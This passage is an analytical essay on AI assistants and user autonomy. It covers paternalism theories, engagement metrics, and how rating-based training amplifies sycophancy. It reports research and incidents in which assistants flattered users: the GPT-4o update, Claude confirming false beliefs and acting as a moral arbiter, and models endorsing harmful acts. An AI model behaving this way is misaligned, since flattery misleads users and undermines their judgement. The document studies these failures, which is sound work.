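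The answer also depends on when someone asks. *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) found that people tend to regret what they did more in the short run and what they failed to do more in the long run. A survey the next day would pick up the office worker's regret if he sent the letter, but it would probably miss the regret he felt ten years later if he stayed.

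#### Being glad afterwards

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Elizabeth Harman disputes the idea that if regret shows a choice was bad, gladness shows it was good. Expecting to be glad later is often a good reason to do something, such as finishing a dull task. But suppose parents are deciding whether to have their deaf baby treated so that the child can hear. They may expect that, if they decline, they will later be glad they did, because they will love the particular person their child has become, and deafness will have shaped that person's life. Harman thinks their gladness could be entirely reasonable and still not show that they should decline, because it would come from an attachment that did not exist when they chose.

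A man who has stayed up late talking to a companion chatbot for a year may be glad that he kept talking, because he is now attached to it. His gladness is a reason not to take the chatbot away abruptly, but it doesn't show that he was right to begin. Regret can mislead too. Someone who gives up a musical career for a family may miss the music badly and still have chosen well.

Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. So low rates of regret don't prove that users chose well.

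#### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices that people cannot evaluate beforehand because they don't know what the result will be like for them. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Villiger's *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026) separates two difficulties in such choices. Would-be parents cannot know what parenthood will be like until they have a child, and having one may change what they value. Someone who loved parties may come to prefer evenings at home. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, does not specify how much weight to give the earlier and later preferences.

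Villiger doubts that an AI system could help would-be parents by collecting the experiences of millions of parents, even if it drew every correct conclusion from its data. In the standard theory, numbers for how good an outcome is have an arbitrary zero point and unit size, like degrees of temperature. If a parent's life rates 80 on her own scale, a would-be parent learns nothing from that number until someone can match her scale to his. Matching them would require at least two fixed points common to both scales, and Villiger thinks these probably don't exist.

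Most requests to an assistant do not involve a choice that could change what the person wants. The man who wants to stay up late has done it before and knows how he feels the next day. The woman who wants to open a restaurant may be in a different position, since running one for five years could change what she wants from work. An assistant can still tell her how often restaurants fail, but it cannot predict whether she will be glad overall that she opened one.

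Regret therefore deserves the most weight when people judge the choice by values they already held and by what they could have known at the time. Repeated regret also deserves more weight. If the man has regretted most of his late nights for three months, bad luck probably isn't the reason. A single regret about a failed restaurant is much weaker evidence.

### When the adviser is a company's product

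Mill and Feinberg were writing mainly about governments. A company that declines to send a letter does not coerce the office worker as a law would, because he can still email it himself. But an assistant can in some ways influence him more than a law does, because it talks to him in private and he may ask it for advice every day.

An assistant with a memory may have a record of what a user planned at lunch and of his complaints about being tired, which no legislator has. This weakens Mill's argument that outsiders know too little to interfere. But the assistant has only the information that the user gives it or that other data reveal. It may have no record that his sister has agreed to take the children to school tomorrow so that he can sleep.

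Commercial interest is a more serious difficulty. Villiger, drawing on work by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, points out that a system can become better at predicting people's preferences by changing them. A streaming service may keep recommending films that a viewer only half likes, and repeated exposure may lead the viewer to like them. The same could happen with a chatbot whose maker profits from longer sessions. If its users gradually came to want longer sessions, they would be better off as judged by themselves and would report few regrets. Neither standard works well if the company can influence the judgement it uses as evidence.

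Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should satisfy people's preferences and also control how their systems change them. They want these changes to be free of manipulation, and they want the person to endorse them on reflection. The aim is sensible, but the assistant may also influence that reflection. A check by someone who gains nothing from the user's answer would be more convincing.

Conly's argument also applies poorly to companies. She relies on a democratically elected government to make paternalistic laws, and she argues that because everyone shares the same weaknesses in reasoning, no group has a right to rule the others. A product team has no democratic mandate. Its users can leave, but they cannot vote it out, and they may not know what it has decided for them.

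A large product also gives similar advice to many people. A cautious uncle might talk his niece out of opening a restaurant, but a popular assistant that is slightly too cautious may lead thousands of people to drop plans that would have worked. Mill valued "experiments of living" partly because people learn from one another's unusual choices. An assistant that steered everyone towards the choices most people don't regret would leave them fewer such experiments to learn from.

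There is some evidence that users let an assistant judge how they live. Sharma and colleagues describe a pattern in which Claude acted as a moral arbiter on spending, dating, careers, gaming and other personal matters, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. It told users what they "should" and "must" do without directing them back to their own values. Users kept asking questions such as "is this okay" and often adopted its judgements as their own standards. So an assistant can undermine people's authority over their own lives even when it gives them the advice they ask for.

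### Reasoning with the user

Some philosophers think an assistant should help people work out what they want. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines an adviser that keeps one model of how its user currently lives and another of the person the user hopes to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them. This is difficult when the user rejects the second model. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian has told the adviser she wants to return to her diet. She later asks whether to eat the meat a generous host is offering, and when the adviser reminds her of her aim, she denies having that aim.

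Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her values, or she may be making excuses for a lapse. An adviser that always holds users to their old values would trap people who have changed, but always accepting the latest statement would help people excuse their lapses. Lang calls this dilemma the Anchoring Problem.

His solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser points out gaps between what the user has said she values and what she does. It asks, for example, whether she has found her aims this demanding before and kept to them anyway, and what is different now. By default it supports the values she has endorsed on reflection, but she can challenge it. It expects a fuller explanation for a sudden, large change than for a small one with an obvious cause. She has to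 show that her values have changed, but not that the new ones are right. If she can't show that they have changed, the adviser does not update its picture of her, but it does not veto her choice either.

Lang also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes, mistakenly, that doing so is wrong. A lapse from considered judgement can therefore be the first sign of better values, so an adviser should not assume that the original plan should take priority.

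The proposal suits the uncertainty about reversals better than any fixed rule, because the adviser asks for the information needed to distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. But it exists only as a design, and Lang acknowledges serious risks. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, and a user may accept a false claim about himself and then live up to it. Isolated or impressionable people are most at risk, and they may include many of those who talk to a companion chatbot at night. Lang suggests that an adviser should by default use only text and make factual claims with as little bias as possible. He leaves open how it should treat people who have little insight into themselves or little capacity for long discussion. An articulate user might persuade the adviser to give way, while someone who simply wants another hour of company would have to justify himself to software.

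Villiger thinks an assistant should have a smaller role. In some hard choices, such as whether to become a doctor or a philosopher, neither option is better, but they are not equally good either. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people settle such choices by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. Villiger thinks an assistant can suggest considerations, but they become the person's reasons only if the person recognises and adopts them. If the assistant announced which career was better, it would hide that the choice was still open.

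*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training assistants to follow written principles, includes a simpler principle that the assistant should make clear any risks the person may not have considered, and then respect their choice. Unlike Lang's adviser, an assistant following this rule would not press the user about his aspirations. The rule works well when someone lacks information, but it gives less guidance when they know the risks and are too angry to weigh them.

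### The three requests

A follower of Mill or Feinberg would let the man go on talking because, though tired, he knows when his alarm will ring, and an hour's sleep is a small loss. Thaler and Sunstein would probably add a reminder of the time, particularly if he had said earlier that he wanted to stop. Conly would have to weigh how a compulsory cut-off would affect everyone who chats at night. Allcott and colleagues found that self-control problems vary widely among social media users. If they vary as widely among chatbot users, the cut-off might fail even Conly's test. Lang's adviser would ask what had changed since lunch, and should accept the answer that the man had begun to talk about his father.

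The restaurant case produces the least disagreement. Mill would want someone to argue with the woman. Feinberg would add that she cannot voluntarily take a risk she doesn't know about, so she should hear about the rent before she signs the lease. Thaler and Sunstein could have the assistant mention the rent by default. Lang's adviser would point out that she wants a restaurant that lasts but has asked not to hear what might make it fail. Once she knows, all of them would leave the decision to her. Conly, who would limit debt, might consider a legal limit on how much of the woman's savings she can stake, but Conly would have to count the good restaurants it would prevent.

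For the office worker, Feinberg's standard supports a short delay, because anger makes the choice less voluntary and he may not be able to get his job back. Thaler and Sunstein could have the assistant save the letter as a draft and keep the send button visible. Lang's adviser would ask whether he had wanted to leave before today's argument. Conly could support a compulsory wait if evidence showed that it did people more good than harm. If he still wants to resign the next morning, knowing about the bonus, Feinberg, Thaler and Sunstein would have the assistant send the letter, and Lang's adviser would not try to stop him. To justify blocking it even then, Conly would need to show that people who resign after a night's thought usually undermine their own goals, and many of them may be right to leave.

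## What time spent tells a product about what people want

A company that wants to serve its users' reflective preferences has to find out what they are, but most of its evidence is about behaviour. If a man talks to a companion chatbot from one until two in the morning, the company records an hour of use whether he treasured the conversation or just couldn't stop. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem for a feed, the stream of posts or videos that a platform picks for each user. In the model, a platform that wants only to please its users can still make them worse off because it treats time spent as a sign of what they want.

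### A feed with two selves

The user in the model looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item hooks the user's impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still has something to gain from the next one with probability q. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also takes time that would be worth W to the user elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, as with potato chips, and q its "span".

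A session has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is still gaining, so the user stays whatever the impulsive self does. The user sees the first item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. These add up to 1/(1−q) items on average. In the second part the reflective self has had enough, and the user stays only as long as each item hooks the impulsive self. That adds p + p² + p³ and so on, or p/(1−p) items. The expected length of the session, T, is therefore:

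T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

The reflective self gains v from each item in the first part but gives up W for every item in the session. Its net utility, S, is what the session is worth after subtracting the time:

S = v/(1−q) − W × T

Kleinberg and colleagues write this as (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p). If S would be negative, the reflective self foresees this, so the user never opens the feed.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5. The user wants five items on average and sees six. The five are worth 10, and subtracting 1 for each of the six leaves a net utility of 4. The table shows what happens if the platform then changes its content.

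| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Longer span | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 if the user came | −4, so the user stays away |

Raising p to 0.8 and raising q to 0.875 both lengthen the session from six items to nine. One change removes most of the user's benefit from the feed, and the other nearly doubles that benefit. A platform that measured only session length could not tell the two changes apart, even if it aimed to please its users.

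If the platform keeps raising p and changes nothing else, sessions grow until p reaches about 0.83. At that point the user sees ten items and gains nothing overall, and any further rise makes them quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for changes of this kind, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero net utility. They compare the sudden exit to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

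This exit depends on foresight. A user who didn't realise how hard the feed had become to stop using would keep opening it at a p of 0.9 and lose 4 each time. The model also leaves out habit, which accounted for about half of the estimated overuse in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. And it treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, though Sugden and others dispute the idea of a true inner chooser.

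### When longer sessions are a good sign

Moreish content can be good for people, because what hooks them may also be what they enjoy. Suppose that in the example each rise of 0.1 in p also raises v by 0.08, starting from a v of 2 when p is zero. As p rises from zero to 0.5, both selves benefit, with the session growing from five items to six and net utility rising from 5 to 6. After that the session keeps growing but net utility falls. At a p of 0.8 the user sees nine items and net utility is 4.2, and just below 0.9 the user sees more than 13 items and gains nothing. A company that saw engagement and satisfaction rise together in early tests might wrongly expect this to continue.

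Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content with the longest sessions isn't the best for users, there are only two reasons. It may be more moreish (harder to stop consuming), or it may have a longer span (more items worth consuming) and a lower value per item. Their example of a longer span is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If one video on fixing a tap is worth 6 and takes time worth 1, the viewer gains 5. If three videos of the same length cover the same ground, each is worth 2, and the viewer gains only 3. Engagement has tripled, but not through a lapse of self-control, because each video was worth more than the time it took.

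Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, because people then stay longer mainly when they still have something to gain. The paper shows that if moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.05 and value (v) always stays within 0.05 of 2, then with sessions of about five items, users lose at most about 0.6 out of a possible 5 or so when a platform maximises engagement. A platform for chess lessons might come close to meeting these conditions, but one that mixes lessons with celebrity gossip probably would not.

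### Data that would separate the cases

A company can ask people how long they meant to stay. In the example, users of both feeds see nine items, but users of the more moreish feed want five and users of the feed with the longer span want eight. The gap between how many items people want and how many they see depends only on p. But it would be a poor target, because a company could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

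Companies can also ask people after a session whether it was time well spent, and compare the answers with how long they stayed. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. Surveys produce far less data than behaviour logs, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where engagement is a reliable guide to what people want, and relying on engagement only in those cases.

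The number of people who come at all is also informative, because people differ in what else they could do with their time. The original feed in the example attracts anyone whose time is worth less than about 1.67 per item. Making it more moreish lowers that limit to 1.11, while lengthening its span raises it to 1.78. So if the average session grows while the busiest people leave, the feed has probably become worse. A company that averages only over its remaining users would miss this.

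Interrupting people is another way to test why they stay. Someone who still wants something from the feed will usually dismiss a suggestion to take a break, while someone who has stayed only on impulse gets a chance to leave. OpenAI could therefore learn something from how many people stop when ChatGPT suggests a break, though some may stop just because the message annoys them. Autoplay removes a chance to stop, so if turning it on increases viewing of gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

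People's attempts to control a feed can make their behaviour harder to interpret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that profits from long sessions. If lively music keeps this person listening for ten songs and calm music for five, the service profits more from lively music unless the person rejects it more than half the time, bringing its average below five songs. People who don't know to do this, or can't keep it up, will go on getting the music that distracts them.

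### What happens in real feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see more like it.

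Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when its algorithm ranked tweets than when the most recent came first. But people rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). That is a very small difference, and it should have been larger if time spent were a good measure of what people want. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets, and its selection as a whole was 0.47 standard deviations angrier. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' view that engagement can be a fair guide to some content and a bad guide to other content in the same feed.

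Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This selection was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, and it was about as hostile towards that side as the algorithm's. So people may say they want less disagreement as well as less anger. The pool of tweets was small, half of it was chosen for engagement, and nobody used the resulting feed for any length of time.

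In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about general values such as tradition, caring and achievement. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed, then measured which posts the algorithm promoted. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between a person's values and the posts of the accounts they followed was 0.30, while the match with what the algorithm promoted was −0.15. In a second sample, the latter was slightly positive for Republicans and still negative for Democrats.

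People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but their replies showed little or no such pattern, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues cite documents showing that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suspect that when users argue with posts they dislike, X shows them more such posts, but they did not test this directly. Their data on individual behaviour also cover only 961 actions by 149 people. A mismatch in values doesn't prove that a post was unwelcome, since someone who cares about kindness may still want to read about a war.

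*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that unpleasant content holds people's attention. The researchers randomly hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, which reduced the time people spent and the number of ads they saw. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports that the experiment had 742 users. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts make people curious, which would make the posts moreish in the sense of the model.

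Spending less time on a product doesn't always leave people better off. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five feed rankings on 9,386 Americans using Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. The rankings were meant to improve political discussion, for example by promoting compassionate posts or adding reliable news. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, but participants reported slightly worse experiences across the three platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), mostly in the groups that received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The researchers had chosen the rankings for their social benefits, and no participant had asked for them. A company that replaces engagement with its own idea of good content may therefore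 also fail to give users what they want.

#### Asking people what they want to see

Some researchers have let people describe a whole feed instead of asking them about one post at a time. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. Other participants, who specified their wishes through a structured manual method, were almost evenly split. Asking people what they want can therefore help, but the result depends on how researchers ask.

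People may also give answers that make them look good. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this by having 20 young Americans design a news feed for an invented person. They had selected people who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable sources. The resulting feeds used more reliable sources than a feed built to maximise engagement, and the participants judged them more satisfying. But the participants didn't have to use these feeds themselves when they were tired and more likely to act on impulse.

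### From feeds to assistants

The model applies to a conversation if we treat each of the assistant's replies as an item. A reply that ends with a hint of one more surprising fact may have a high p, while one that starts a useful new line of thought raises q. Either kind of reply could explain the man's extra hour with the companion chatbot, and the length of the conversation doesn't show which one did.

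Suggested follow-up questions under a reply may have a similar effect. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to feeds that let the user choose among several items. More options make it more likely that the user finds something good, but also that something appeals to the impulsive self. If each suggestion has a 20% chance of tempting someone to click without thinking, the chance that at least one does is 49% with three suggestions and 74% with six. In most of the cases the paper works through, the number of options that maximises engagement is higher than the number that is best for the user. In one case the opposite is true, because users who fear getting drawn in become choosier.

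Unlike a feed, an assistant often succeeds by ending the task quickly. If it gave one step per message, engagement would rise but the user would benefit less, as with the three videos on fixing a tap. But a short conversation can also mean that the user gave up. If the user wanted a spreadsheet formula, the company learns more from whether the formula worked, or whether the user came back an hour later with the same problem, than from the conversation's length. Companionship has no finishing point, so a companion chatbot is closer to a feed.

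How often people return, which OpenAI says it tracks, is probably better evidence of what they want than how long they stay. In the model, people come back only if they expect to gain, but real users may also return out of habit or because their employer has told them to use the product.

Unlike a feed, an assistant writes its replies for one person. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a feed to a party host who can "bioengineer chips" to maximise how many the guests eat, but a feed has to choose among posts that somebody has made. An assistant can adjust the tone, length and ending of every reply to its reader, so its maker could reach combinations of p, q and v that no existing post offers. That could produce a chatbot that is better company for the man and also easier to leave at midnight. If the company chose between versions by session length, it might instead get one that is worse company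 and harder to leave.

Personalized replies are also harder to evaluate. A platform can show the same video to thousands of people and survey some of them to learn how much it makes people want to keep watching. Users of an assistant rarely see the same reply, so its makers have to look for general features, such as ending with a question, that lengthen conversations without making users more satisfied.

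How a company earns its money affects how much reason it has to check whether time spent reflects what people want. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (2024), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski show that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms users if it keeps them there longer. With subscriptions this incentive disappears, because people will pay less for a product that harms them. The result assumes that a product doesn't become more valuable to each user when others use it, which may be more realistic for an assistant than for a social network. But a company that sells subscriptions can still mistake long sessions for satisfaction, and subscribers who haven't noticed a harm will keep paying.

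An assistant's clearest advantage over a feed is that it can ask people what they want in conversation. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behaviour cannot reveal what people want to want, the kind of preference that matters in Frankfurt's account of autonomy, and that a recommender system could hardly avoid asking users directly. A feed has to interrupt people with a survey to do this, but a chatbot can ask the man at the start of the evening when he would like to stop, and the next day whether he was glad he stayed.

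## How user ratings teach an assistant to please

A company can also ask people to rate an assistant's answers. Ratings seem to be better evidence than time spent because they at least express an opinion, but most people rate an answer soon after reading it. The woman with the restaurant plan can tell at once whether an answer pleases her, but may need a year to find out whether it was right about the rent. If a company trains its assistant on these ratings, users' slight preference for pleasing answers can give the assistant a strong tendency to please.

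### One flattering answer in training

Suppose many people paste business plans like hers into an assistant and ask whether the plan is good. Half the time the assistant calls the plan excellent, and the other half it points out that the rent is too high for the takings.

The company shows pairs of these answers to raters and asks which is better. Suppose 60% choose the flattering one. Some may like its tone, and few will have the figures to check the rent.

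The company then trains a preference model to give each answer a score, or reward, that predicts these choices. Developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. The probability depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B), which equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A. If 60% choose the flattering answer, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

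In the last step, the company trains the assistant to give answers with higher rewards. With no restraint, the assistant would end up giving only the highest-scoring answer, even if it scored highest because of an error in the preference model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The training then aims for the highest value of:

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

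The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new assistant gives every answer exactly as often as the old one. The number τ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Let g be the reward gap, p₀ the old probability of the flattering answer and p the new one. With only two possible answers, the training has to maximise:

p × g − τ × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−p₀))]

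Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of p, which is easiest to write as odds:

new odds = old odds × e^(g/τ)

In the example, the old odds are even and g is ln 1.5. If τ is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The assistant now gives the flattering answer about 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

The table shows how often the assistant would flatter after training with other values, again starting from even odds.

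| Raters preferring flattery | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

When τ is 1, the assistant flatters exactly as often as raters prefer it to. With a weaker penalty, it flatters almost every time, even though 40% of raters wanted to hear about the rent. The preference model also gives the same result whether every rater would choose flattery six times in ten, or 60% of them always want praise and 40% always want criticism. In the second case, the company could please both groups by having the assistant ask people which they want.

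This kind of training mainly strengthens tendencies a model already has, so the result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. If it flattered in only one of every thousand answers, the same training would raise the rate to about 5%, and if it never flattered, it would not start.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula for the new odds assumes that training reaches the best possible result, but developers usually stop earlier. They also cannot adjust one answer by itself, because changing how the model responds to business plans may change how it answers questions about essays or marriages. The formula also assumes that the preference model has estimated the raters' 60% exactly, but a real preference model is trained on only a sample of comparisons and has to generalise from them. It may learn that raters like praise and then give high scores to praise that raters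 would have disliked.

Bradley and Terry's formula adds the assumption that a single scale of rewards explains all the raters' choices. Under this assumption, if raters prefer a witty answer to a thorough one, and a thorough one to a brief one, they must prefer the witty answer to the brief one by a still wider margin. People don't always choose so consistently. The formula also applies to comparisons, whereas a thumbs up rates one answer, so a company that uses thumbs needs another way to turn them into rewards.

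Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ, so the value of τ can only be interpreted alongside the scale of the rewards. The ratio of 58 to 1 is therefore not an estimate for any actual assistant. Whatever the scale, the assistant will flatter more if raters give better marks to flattery, the reward follows their marks, and nothing else in training discourages flattery.

Hiring more raters would not help, because the company would only measure the 60% more precisely. It would have to give the raters better information, or ask people for their judgement after they have seen the consequences.

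### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of its ChatGPT model GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

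An invented extension of the restaurant example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.5 higher for the critical answer than for flattery, and τ is still 0.1. With the main reward alone, the assistant would flatter less than 1% of the time. If the company adds user ratings that are 0.41 higher for flattery, the critical answer still has the higher total reward, but by so little that the assistant flatters 28% of the time. If the company then gives the user ratings 1.5 times as much weight, flattery has the higher total and the rate rises to 75%.

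Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks included no evaluation for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

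The A/B test was badly suited to catching this error. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage. If the new reward had taught the model to please people in the moment, all of these would probably have improved.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn version had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, so it could have encouraged an office worker who wanted to resign twenty minutes after an argument.

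OpenAI said in its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model that behaved badly, even if users liked it in A/B tests.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to present the episode as an honest mistake, but little to gain from admitting that it overrode its own testers. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. The company called that explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model with only the thumbs data removed. User ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

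### Ratings of conversations with Claude

OpenAI's account concerns one faulty update. Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in ordinary use of another assistant, Claude. They graded the 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 for three kinds of distortion, each on a scale from none to severe: false beliefs (reality distortion), moral judgements left to the assistant (value judgement distortion) and value-laden decisions left to it (action distortion).

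A transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these harms. They found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Such rates can still affect many people. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

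About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of use, so a company that looked only at its overall average could miss a problem that was fairly common among people asking for personal advice.

Reality distortion came most often from flattery and rarely from outright invention. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion or a hope. Claude did, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED" or "you're absolutely right", and the user built further claims on the answer. Most of these conversations escalated. The woman who asks for nothing but praise is making a similar request, though her plan is far more ordinary than the conspiracies in the severe cases.

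In the separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received above-average approval across subjects, so the reason was not just that people enjoy personal conversations more than technical ones. Users who already regretted acting on Claude's help gave low ratings, which suggests that ratings can correct a harm that people notice before they rate. But in the December conversations, signs that someone had adopted a false belief (0.048%) were more than twice as common as signs that someone had acted against their own values, and most of the people with false beliefs showed no regret.

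#### Testing a preference model

The calculation above suggests that a company using such ratings as its only reward would get more of these conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers had the same fault. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite distortion, for instance by asking Claude to settle a moral question for the user. For each prompt, they generated 32 answers and selected the one the preference model scored highest from samples of increasing size. The larger the sample, the more the result depends on the preference model's scores.

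Suppose half of the possible answers encourage distortion, and a preference model picks one of four answers sampled at random. If it always ranked those that encourage distortion higher, it would pick one 94% of the time, because only 6% of samples would contain none. If it always ranked them lower, it would pick one only 6% of the time, when all four answers encouraged distortion. If its rankings were unrelated to distortion, the rate would stay at 50% at any sample size.

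The actual preference model gave distorting answers about the same scores as other answers, so using it to choose from more answers barely changed the rate of distorting ones. This is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, perhaps because the company had also trained the model to reward honesty. But because the reward gap was near zero, training on this preference model would not remove an existing tendency to flatter.

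The prompts were not typical of real use, and the grading was noisy. The researchers found pairs of answers that gave identical advice, but only the answer that added a phrase such as "but you know best" was graded as sound. Their grades of real conversations were also approximate. Over 95% were within one level of a human's grade, but one level is the difference between mild and moderate.

The larger problem is that the researchers only observed what people did, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. To find out whether flattery itself raises ratings, researchers have to randomly choose which users to flatter.

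### Experiments on flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models side with their users, counting an answer as sycophantic if it endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

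The study used three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers had endorsed the asker's action in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48% more often on average. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, because the paper labels each model's result with its difference from the human 39%. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The third set contained 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The published article reports that the models' rate across the whole study was 49% above that of humans.

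The Decoder describes one case from the study, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The rates for general advice and harmful acts leave out answers that took no clear side. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 general questions. So these models usually agreed with the user when they gave a verdict, but most of the time they gave none.

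The three experiments had 2,405 American participants, and the researchers registered their planned analyses in advance. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each person then read an answer that either supported or criticised what they had supposedly done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical model over eight turns.

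| Change in the flattered group, compared with the criticised group | Two imagined-dispute experiments | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants gave these ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, so the 10% fall in the third experiment was about half a point. They also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

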